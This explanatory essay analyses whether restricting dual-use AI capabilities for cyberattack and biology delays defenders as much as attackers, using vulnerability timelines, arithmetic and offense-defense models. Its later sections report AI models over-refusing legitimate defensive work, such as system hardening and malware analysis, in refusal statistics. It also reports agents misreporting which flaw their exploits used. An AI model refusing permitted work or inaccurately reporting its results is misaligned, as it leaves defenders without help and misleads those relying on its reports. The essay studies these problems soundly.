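# Whether restricting dual-use AI capabilities also delays the defenders who need them

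## What is restricted, and who the attackers and defenders are

The companies that build the most capable AI models withhold from most customers some abilities that would help people break into computers or make biological weapons. One purpose is to give the rest of society time to prepare. But the people who do the technical work of preparing, by repairing software, responding to break-ins or developing vaccines, could often use the same abilities. People in AI policy disagree about whether the delay helps these defenders or only makes them wait. The dispute has had practical consequences since early 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic now choose which customers may use their strongest models for computer security.

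OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. A user names a flaw in React, a software library used by many websites, links to the public notice about it, and asks for a program that exploits it, with instructions. An engineer who has just installed the fix might ask for this to test whether the fix works, and an intruder looking for websites without the fix might use the same words. GPT-5.5 in its ordinary configuration refuses, and at most offers milder help, such as a script that checks which version is running. For a user OpenAI has vetted, the same model writes a vulnerable test server, the exploit and the instructions, but refuses to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant, does that. OpenAI chose the example to explain its vetting program,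 so it doesn't show how often engineers meet such refusals.

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that someone can abuse, an *exploit* is a working method of abusing it, and a *patch* is the change that removes it. A *dual-use capability* is an ability of an AI model that serves both attack and defense. The clearest example is finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the sample request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in a repair or a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in biology, in which researchers made trivial modifications to a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic.

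### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is usually a programmer's mistake that ships with the software and may go unnoticed for years. If an attacker finds it first, the maintainers have no patch to offer because they do not know the flaw exists. Security professionals call such a flaw a *zero-day* because the maintainers have had zero days to fix it. The targets can only rely on general precautions, such as monitoring their networks for odd behavior.

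A researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported the React flaw on November 29, 2025, through a program in which Meta rewards people for such reports. The flaw had been present since version 19.0 and remained in three further releases. According to React's (2025) timeline, Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day, and the developers had a fix on December 1. They spent two days testing the fix with hosting companies, which also put temporary protections in place, and on December 3 they published the patch and announced the flaw. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in React Server Components and Next.js* (2025) lists its severity as 10.0, the top of the scale. An attacker without an account could run code on somebody else's server by sending it a specially written web request.

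Four days from report to patch is fast, but publication also informs attackers, who can find the mistake by comparing the old code with the new. Each operator of an affected website then has to install the patch separately. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (React2Shell is the flaw's nickname) dates the first scanning and attempted break-ins to within hours of the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*, citing Amazon's cloud division, names two groups linked to Chinese state interests among those attempting break-ins. Jones (2026), in *React2Shell Reflections*, recounts that a public exploit was available within 30 hours of the patch, while many systems were still unpatched. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a case study from Japan's computer emergency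 response center, describes several attackers using the flaw in the same case within a short time, with a defaced website among the results.

A model can assist two kinds of attack. In a zero-day attack, the hard part is finding the flaw, so a model that finds flaws helps whoever runs it first. Once a flaw has been published, attackers race to write exploits before defenders install patches. A model that writes exploits speeds up the attackers and also lets defenders check that a patch works, but a defender such as a hospital still has to install the patch on its own servers.

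### Attackers and defenders

An attacker, for present purposes, is anyone who uses a capability to harm others or to enter systems without permission. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts attackers on computers into six kinds, following the Canadian government and IBM:

- Nation-states have large teams, secret tools and networks that let them deny involvement.
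- Criminals mostly want money, often through ransomware, and some are state hackers moonlighting.
- Terrorists want disruption or destruction but have so far shown little technical skill.
- Hacktivists deface websites and leak documents for a cause.
- Thrill seekers do it for fun, mostly with tools that other people have published.
- Insiders can do great damage with little skill because they already have access.

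Withholding a model presumably hinders a thrill seeker more than a state agency. The agency employs its own exploit writers and can carry on without the model, whereas the thrill seeker can do little beyond what the available tools allow.

A defender is anyone whose work protects others from attack. In software, that includes the maintainers who write patches, the security teams who install them and watch for intruders, and the incident responders who clean up after attacks. In biology, it includes researchers who develop vaccines or screen orders for dangerous genetic material. Lohn points out that the defender and the target are often different organizations. A company may buy antivirus software from one firm and protection against floods of traffic from another, and it relies on the developers of all its software for patches. Small organizations depend most on this outside help because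 they cannot afford large security teams. A refusal that slows down a software maintainer can therefore hurt people who use the software but have never used an AI model.

Attackers and defenders can use the same methods. Penetration testers break into systems with the owners' permission, and governments enter rival networks partly to disrupt attacks being prepared there. Authorization distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal hacker, but a model generally cannot determine from the request whether the user has it.

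### Forms of restriction

Developers commonly start by rewarding the model during training for turning down certain requests, which builds the behavior into the model itself. A *refusal* is any denial by the model or by a filter around it, whether or not the user had a legitimate purpose. Trained refusals depend heavily on wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) drew on 2,390 real examples from a student network-defense competition. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. Telling the model that the user was authorized to do the task made refusals more frequent, which is a problem for honest users because they have few other ways to show in a chat window that their request is legitimate.

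Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. Their mistakes can be harder to predict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safety checks around GPT-6 Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some with no obvious connection to security.

A model's training can still block vetted users after the filters are removed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tested a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining an administrator's powers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary configuration and 2.0% for vetted users without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built the test out of the riskiest kinds of work, and requests for routine code review would presumably succeed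 much more often. Still, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

Account checks base the decision on the person rather than the request. The developer verifies who the user is and what the work is for, then grants *vetted access*, which carries fewer restrictions. Legitimate users must complete paperwork and accept monitoring, and anyone who cannot document a role in security keeps the default restrictions. Checks can also lead to tighter restrictions, as when OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

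In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access to a model first and more people access later, so everyone else has to wait. Governments can lengthen that wait. In June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them, and two weeks later the government let one of them, Mythos 5, return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. When defenders got access therefore depended on a government's approval as well as a company's.

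A developer can also decline to release a model to the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview after warning about its ability to find software flaws. Engineers outside the few organizations with access can't get help by rewording a request, because they can't use the model.

The most thorough method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers can leave it out of the training data or try to erase it afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of virology in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. A model that knows less virology may be less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to students and to scientists fighting disease. Vetting these users cannot give them access to knowledge the model lacks, so the developer would have to keep a second, complete model for those it approves.

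Most of these controls depend on the model running on the developer's machines. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from such a model, although they consider unlearning harder to undo.

### How far the capability has come

OpenAI rates its models for cyber risk on a scale whose upper levels are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human intervention.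 A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that took effect when a hardened browser opened a single file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

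In early November, OpenAI released a specialized successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of that search at $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, but also cites a more cautious description of the 948 as "potential issues".

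### Why developers restrict, and the objection

The case for restriction is largely about time. OpenAI describes a narrowing window in which to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner explains that the window closes because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly once one developer has reached it. What needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. It is therefore nearly impossible to keep a fixed capability from attackers forever.

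Toner calls the interval between the first models with a dangerous capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, during which society knows roughly what is coming and can prepare. Delaying release modestly or forecasting the capability earlier lengthens the buffer. She sketches some ways to use it, including building defensive software with the best models available, teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this work needs no advanced AI. Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of work *adaptation*, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. It can make misuse harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short for any of this, for instance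 if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

A restriction that is too broad may also reduce the buffer it creates. Bengio and colleagues warn that it could slow the spread of defensive tools, because automated searches for vulnerabilities help both attackers and defenders. A stronger version of this worry, the *symmetry objection*, holds that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, so a restriction delays both equally and the balance between them is no better when it ends.

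## When a delay leaves the balance between attack and defense unchanged

The symmetry objection is a claim about dates, so a little arithmetic shows when it holds. The letters and numbers here are an illustration and come from no published source. Let A be the day on which attackers can first use a capability, and D the day on which defenders can. Access alone protects nobody, because defenders still have to find flaws, write patches, test them and install them. The time they need for this is the *adoption lag*, L, so their protection is ready on day D + L. The *exposure window* is the time attackers have before then:

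exposure window = D + L − A, or zero if that is negative

If a restriction delays defenders by d days and attackers by a days, the period in which attackers have the capability and defenders don't changes by d − a days. The symmetry objection is the case where d equals a, which leaves the length of that period unchanged.

### Five cases

Suppose defenders need 120 days to turn access to a capability into protection, and both sides would get the capability on day 0 without a restriction.

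| Case | Attackers can use it | Defenders can use it | Protection is ready | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | day 0 | day 0 | day 120 | 120 days |
| Both sides wait 90 days | day 90 | day 90 | day 210 | 120 days |
| Only attackers wait 90 days | day 90 | day 0 | day 120 | 30 days |
| Only defenders wait 90 days | day 0 | day 90 | day 210 | 210 days |
| Both sides wait 90 days, but the protective work needs no restricted model and starts on day 0 | day 90 | day 90 | day 120 | 30 days |

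When both sides wait, the window opens later but stays the same length, as the objection predicts. When only attackers wait, it shrinks to 30 days. Defenders would get the same result from a 90-day *head start* in access. The head start must be as long as the adoption lag to close the window completely.

In the worst case, only defenders wait. This could happen if criminals removed the safeguards from a capable open-weight model while a hospital's security team was still waiting for a developer to approve its account. An *offensive overhang* is the danger that builds up when attackers have a capability that defenders have been denied. Here it adds 90 days to the window.

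Supporters of an adaptation buffer would reply with the last row, where the restriction delays both sides equally but the window still shrinks by 90 days because defenders used the time. But the row assumes that none of the protective work needs the restricted model. Suppose instead that half of the work, 60 days, does need it. If defenders can do the other half first, they finish that on day 60, get the model on day 90 and are ready on day 150, which leaves a window of 60 days. If the half that needs the model has to come first, they are ready on day 210 and the window is back to 120 days. Software repair often has to follow this second order, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can install a patch for it. A hospital can do more general work early, such as listing all the software it runs and setting up automatic updates, so that later patches go in faster.

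The window measures only time, so a 120-day window in which attackers break into ten companies counts the same as one in which they break into a thousand. Lohn points out that people use "offense-defense balance" for several things, including the incentive to attack, the amount each side spends, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack. The symmetry objection can hold for one of these measures but not for another. Lohn also doubts that settling which side the balance favors is useful, because the goal is to push it further toward defense either way.

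### What the objection assumes

For an equal delay to achieve nothing, all of the following have to be true, at least roughly:

- The restriction holds back attackers and defenders by the same number of days.
- Defenders can do little useful work before they get the restricted model.
- The adoption lag is the same after the delay as it would have been before. Better tools or trained staff could shorten it, and more software in need of repair could lengthen it.
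- Defenders can eventually turn the capability into protection.
- Giving the capability to both sides at once leaves the contest between them where it was.
- Attackers and defenders each move as a group. In practice a state agency may have the capability long before a petty criminal, and a browser maker may be ready long before a school.

The disagreement is about who has to wait for dual-use capabilities and for how long. Few people dispute that the capabilities are dual-use, and Anthropic acknowledged it when announcing its early-access program for Claude Mythos Preview.

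Critics of restriction often claim that it delays defenders more than attackers (in the letters above, that d is larger than a). In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, who runs operations and security at the security vendor Aisle, argues that limits on these models hurt security teams much more than they hinder attackers. She says defenders are short of time, people and tools, whereas budgets and procurement rules rarely hold attackers up. She compares the limits to the export controls on cryptography in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. CEPA, a policy institute, similarly warns that premature government rules may limit or delay defenders' access to the most capable models. Neither Baloo nor CEPA measures the two delays, and Baloo's employer has a commercial interest in the answer.

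Asked for the best argument on the other side, Baloo makes the good point that restrictions matter less for elite state operators than for the much larger group of people who could attack only with a model's help. Controls slow the spread of the capability to that group and raise its costs. The value of a is then close to zero for some attackers and large for others, a difference that a single exposure window doesn't show.

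How long each side waits is an empirical question. The objection also assumes that simultaneous access favors neither side, an assumption several researchers have examined with models.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance usually changes when both sides of a conflict increase their investment in the same proportion. In many conflicts, they argue, growing investment favors attackers at first and defenders later. The balance is often described as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defense. If the ratio were fixed, doubling both budgets would change nothing.

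One of their examples is a border wall. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker walks around it, so a defender who can afford the whole wall gets much more than twice the protection. Searching for software vulnerabilities works in a similar way. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that attackers find x of them and defenders find y, and that each side finds a random selection. A flaw is valuable to the attackers as a zero-day only if the defenders have missed it. The defenders miss a share (N − y)/N of all flaws, so the attackers can expect this many zero-days:

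zero-days = x × (N − y) / N

Garfinkel and Dafoe draw their graphs for a program with ten flaws. If each side finds two, the formula gives the attackers 1.6 zero-days, meaning flaws that only they know. The number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Two sides that search little mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both at first increases the number that only the attackers know. With enough searching, the defenders find nearly all the flaws, and few remain that only the attackers know.

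This matters for the symmetry objection because a better model is, in effect, a larger investment in searching for flaws. If both sides get the model while they are on the rising part of the curve, attackers end up with more zero-days than before, and delaying it for both would have postponed that increase. On the falling part, the same delay postpones a decrease. An equal delay is neutral only if attackers would have as many zero-days after getting the model as before, for example when each side goes from finding two flaws to finding eight.

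The order of access also matters, even when both sides end up with the same capabilities. Suppose each side again starts with two flaws, and a new model raises each side's count to eight. If defenders get the model first, the attackers' expected zero-days drop from 1.6 to 0.4, then return to 1.6 when attackers catch up. If attackers get it first, the number rises to 6.4 before defenders bring it down. These figures come directly from the formula and assume that defenders finish their search before attackers get the model.

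The model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, which assumes they patch it everywhere the same day. Website operators didn't patch the React flaw that quickly. The formula therefore covers the search for zero-days but not the race to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

It also assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the two sides' discoveries to overlap more when they use highly optimized search tools than when they rely on human researchers. More overlap favors defenders, because a flaw that both sides know about can't be a zero-day. If attackers and defenders run the same model, the overlap could be large. Withholding the model from defenders would presumably reduce the overlap.

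Eric Rescorla, whose work Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, claimed in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that defenders find. If so, defensive searching would remove few of the attackers' zero-days, however many flaws it found. A 2017 RAND Corporation study supported this claim, though not conclusively. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a similar result when both sides search little. If each side finds two flaws out of ten, the defenders' work removes, on average, only 0.4 of the attackers' two. The models give different results when defenders can search on a much larger scale, which nobody could do in 2005.

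### Whether defenders can ever find everything

The balance shifts in the defenders' favor only if they reach what Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation, the point at which they have covered nearly every way an attacker could get in. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders may never reach it in missile defense, because interceptors miss and get in each other's way. To reach it in software, defenders would have to find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

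Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated testing and repair can achieve this. They write about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. They assume that each round of testing has at least a minimum chance, ε, of finding any given open attack, that testers repair whatever they find by the next round, and that no later change undoes an earlier repair. If the list of N possible attacks is fixed, defenders eventually close all of them with probability 1, and the chance that any remain open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

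This bound is more sensitive to the chance of finding each attack than to the number of attacks. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left to find. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds, while halving the chance of discovery roughly doubles the number of rounds needed. If a restricted model would have raised that chance substantially, defenders without it have to wait much longer.

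The result changes when the list keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan show that defenders can still cover each attack eventually, but some attack may remain open at any given time, and a persistent attacker needs only one. Real software is probably closer to this case, because programmers keep adding code. The assumption that repairs last is also optimistic, since Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken protections that developers have built into a model.

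Anthropic expects roughly the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. Attackers could gain more from powerful models in the short term if developers release them carelessly, while defenders gain more in the long term by fixing bugs before new code ships. Anthropic says the period in between could be "tumultuous." This is a forecast from a company that sells such models, and no one has measured where on the curve the world now stands. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser, which suggests that defenders relying on older methods had been far from saturation.

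Defenders may also be at different points. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organizations slow to adopt new technology. It notes that customers of the largest technology firms benefit from some of those firms' security spending, for instance through safer phones and cloud services. But those customers often run homegrown software and unusual systems that only they can protect. A model could therefore bring a browser maker close to saturation, while its release leaves a regional water company worse off.

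### When both sides speed up

The models so far concern how much each side finds, while others concern how fast each side works. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of a breach depends on how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past each layer of defense. If AI doubles both speeds, their ratio stays the same, which seems to support the idea that equal access is neutral. But a small change in the ratio has as much effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that the speeds would rise together. Defenders can slow an intruder down by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts, and attackers often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

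*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models an organization's open vulnerabilities as a queue. New flaws join it, and each one leaves when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it, whichever comes sooner. In one example, the arrival rate of new flaws, the speed of attack and the speed of defense all quadruple. The queue stays the same length, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because the whole process runs four times as fast.

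Whether this counts as neutral depends on the measure. Each flaw is as likely as before to end in an exploit, but a company that has to recover from break-ins faces four times as many per month. Delaying both sides equally would then have some value, because everyone would spend the extra months at the slower pace.

Yun and colleagues report 13.23 exploits per unit of time when only the attackers and the arrival of flaws speed up. Their exact figures need some caution, because in this case 20 flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so in the long run at least 17.5 should end in exploits. The fourfold increase in the symmetric case doesn't have this problem, because it follows from speeding everything up equally.

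### An equal uplift that makes things worse

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) reach a more alarming result with a model in which attackers attract other attackers. New flaws appear at random. Defenders take some time to discover each flaw, then patch the flaws in the order they discovered them. Meanwhile, some attackers find the flaw independently, and each attacker working on it draws in more. Every attacker exploits the flaw once, after a random time, and then leaves it alone.

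The number of attackers working on a flaw grows when newcomers join faster than existing attackers finish. Cosandal and colleagues call the difference between these two rates the attack growth rate. They show that the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if two defensive rates are both higher than this growth rate:

- the rate at which defenders discover flaws
- the rate at which they can patch flaws, minus the rate at which new flaws arrive

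If either falls behind, the expected number is infinite. A few flaws stay open for an unusually long time and attract more and more attackers, and these rare cases push the average up without limit, even though attackers don't exploit every flaw endlessly. Real attackers would run out of targets. In a second version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades, the number of attackers eventually declines and the average stays finite. The infinite average is best read as a sign that defenders have lost control of the worst cases.

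In Cosandal and colleagues' main example, the attack growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare patching rate is 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed attack growth, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. The researchers then double the capabilities of both sides. The discovery rate rises to 0.50 and the spare patching rate to 1.20, but attack growth rises to 0.55. Because discovery is now slower than attack growth, the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

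"Equal" has a particular meaning here, so the result refutes the idea that equal access is neutral less directly than it seems to. The doubling applies to four rates: how fast attackers draw in others, how fast they arrive independently, how fast defenders discover flaws and how fast they patch. To isolate the effect of the AI uplift, Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rate at which new flaws arrive and the speed at which each attacker carries out an exploit. Because attackers join twice as fast but take just as long to finish an exploit, the attack growth rate nearly quadruples while the defenders' discovery rate only doubles.

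The choice of fixed rates decides the result. The last two rows below apply the paper's formula to cases that the paper doesn't report.

| Rates doubled | Attack growth | Discovery | Patching minus new flaws | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| The four that Cosandal and colleagues scale | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | infinite |
| Those four and the speed of each exploit | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | about 6.6 |
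| All six | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

Doubling all six rates makes everything happen twice as fast but changes nothing else. Each flaw is still exploited 34 times, but in half the time. Doubling every rate except the one at which new flaws arrive makes defenders much safer, because they patch faster.

It isn't clear which row is most realistic. An AI that writes exploits should speed up each attacker's work. Cosandal and colleagues mention a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut and was running code on a victim's machine in under four hours, which suggests that the speed of exploits does rise. But in the model, a faster attacker also leaves sooner, whereas a real attacker with a working exploit may move on to the next victim, so the figure of 6.6 is probably too optimistic. New flaws may also arrive faster if AI leads people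 to write more software.

The idea of a bottleneck does carry over to restrictions. Before the uplift, patching is the slower of the two defensive rates, so discovering flaws faster would not move the limit at which control is lost. After the uplift, discovery is slower, so better patching would not move the limit. A restriction on flaw-finding models can therefore harm one defender a great deal and another very little, even if both wait the same number of days. Cosandal and colleagues also show that defenders with a fixed budget do best when the two rates are equal.

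### The older dispute over publishing flaws

People in computer security were having a version of this argument long before AI models could find flaws. Publishing a vulnerability informs attackers and defenders at the same time, while keeping it secret leaves both unaware of it, except for attackers who have already found it. The usual compromise is to tell the maintainer first and the public later, which gives the maintainer a head start like the one React's developers had.

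Governments also face this choice. Baloo cites the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which American officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. As she describes it, officials assumed a flaw was dangerous and asked whether disclosure or secrecy would benefit society more.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how AI researchers borrowed this debate. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a phrase from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them also objected that computer security researchers often delay publication by only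 about a month. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against their misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that both camps assumed too much. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because software has properties that other technologies may lack. Maintainers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret helps less, though Rescorla would dispute this last point.

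They propose checking, in any field, whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone," who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but couldn't have made it. This fits Baloo's case for restriction, since a delay mainly affects those attackers. They also propose checking whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists and how expensive it is to spread.

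Their examples show how much the answer can vary:

- A researcher found in 2003 that anyone with a single key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete fix was to give up the master-key system, and somebody would have had to replace the locks by hand in every building.
- Drones can reach an airport or oil plant by countless routes, so defenders can't simply block the path. At the time there was no cheap and effective defense.
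- Instructions for enriching uranium help a country build a bomb. They don't help its neighbor build a better bunker.
- Research on making viruses helps defenders if a treatment can follow within a reasonable time. For some viruses it may not, and there is still no vaccine against HIV.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was more like the master key than like a software bug. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People everywhere recognize each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant share of cases.

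"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" is about publishing research and dates from 2020, before models could find zero-days, so its conclusion doesn't apply to every dual-use model. By the paper's own tests, a model that finds software flaws belongs mostly with computer security, because its discoveries lead to patches. The weak point is getting those patches installed. A browser that updates itself fits the paper's description of software well, whereas a hospital that has to install each patch by hand has some of the problems of a building with a flawed master-key system, where the locks themselves have to be replaced.

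The symmetry objection is harder to sustain in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, so a lead in capability might not protect anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a single study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

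If defenders can't turn a capability into protection at all, their adoption lag never ends. They remain exposed no matter when they get access, and a restriction can only change when that exposure begins. Making both sides wait 90 days then keeps the capability from attackers for 90 days without making defenders any worse off. The symmetry objection is strongest where the capability reliably leads to protection, which among the cases here applies more to software than to biology.

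## What cyber defenders lose when a model refuses or is withheld

Security teams do many kinds of work, from reviewing login records to writing programs that take over a machine. Developers restrict only some of the capabilities used in this work, so a refusal can stop some defenders without affecting others. The number of days a restriction delays defenders, d in the arithmetic above, therefore varies by task.

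### Which tasks need a restricted ability

A *log* is a computer's record of events such as logins, network connections and commands. Reading logs and choosing safe settings require a good knowledge of computers but no skill at attacking them, so any capable general model should be able to help. The same is true of much repair work. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Opus 4.7, which is generally available, patched over 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. We can't tell from this count how serious the flaws were, or how many the users would have fixed anyway. Still, a lot of repair evidently went ahead without the models Anthropic was withholding.

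Malware analysis requires more of a model, which must understand attack code but doesn't have to write any. The analyst has to work out what a malicious program does, which machines it has reached and how to remove it. Often the analyst has only the compiled program, the form a machine runs, and must reconstruct how it works, a process called *reverse engineering*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) lists this among the abilities that OpenAI offered to vetted defenders in April. Reverse engineering is dual-use because an attacker can also use it to look for flaws in commercial software whose source code is secret. Incident responders combine log reading with malware analysis, since an intruder's commands and code end up in the logs.

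Attackers and defenders need the same ability to find flaws, but defenders can get some help finding them without special approval. The public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security problems but refuses to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Specialized models also aren't always better at this work. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws in a body of code and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at finding unknown flaws and building exploits to show the worst an attacker could do with them.

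Building exploits is the defensive task closest to attack, and outsiders may wonder why defenders do it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes one example, OpenAI's search of the kernel, the core of Linux. AI agents first picked out about 7% of the code, the parts that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible bugs there within 12 hours, too many for people to check by hand. A third group tried to trigger each bug and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. Exploit-writing agents then turned the most promising ones into 1,169 programs that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Some of these relied on the same flaw, so the final count was 948.

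OpenAI says the hard part came after discovery, when it had to determine which findings were reproducible, what an attacker could do with them and which the maintainers should see first. A working exploit helps with all three. Without exploits, a maintainer who receives 2,308 reports has to guess where to start.

An exploit can also show whether a patch works, provided it uses the flaw the patch is meant to fix. In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of those exploits had taken over the machine through a different, unknown flaw. A maintainer who tested a working patch with one of those 20 would have seen the attack succeed again and might have rejected the patch.

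### How often models refused student defenders

Older models' refusals didn't follow this order, under which they would have turned down exploit writing often and routine work almost never. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024. A program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't help", and found them in 291.

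| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorization | 11.6% |

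System hardening means choosing safer settings and closing unneeded access points. It requires almost no offensive skill, yet models refused to help with it more often than with anything else. A defender securing a server could therefore lose more help than one looking for vulnerabilities.

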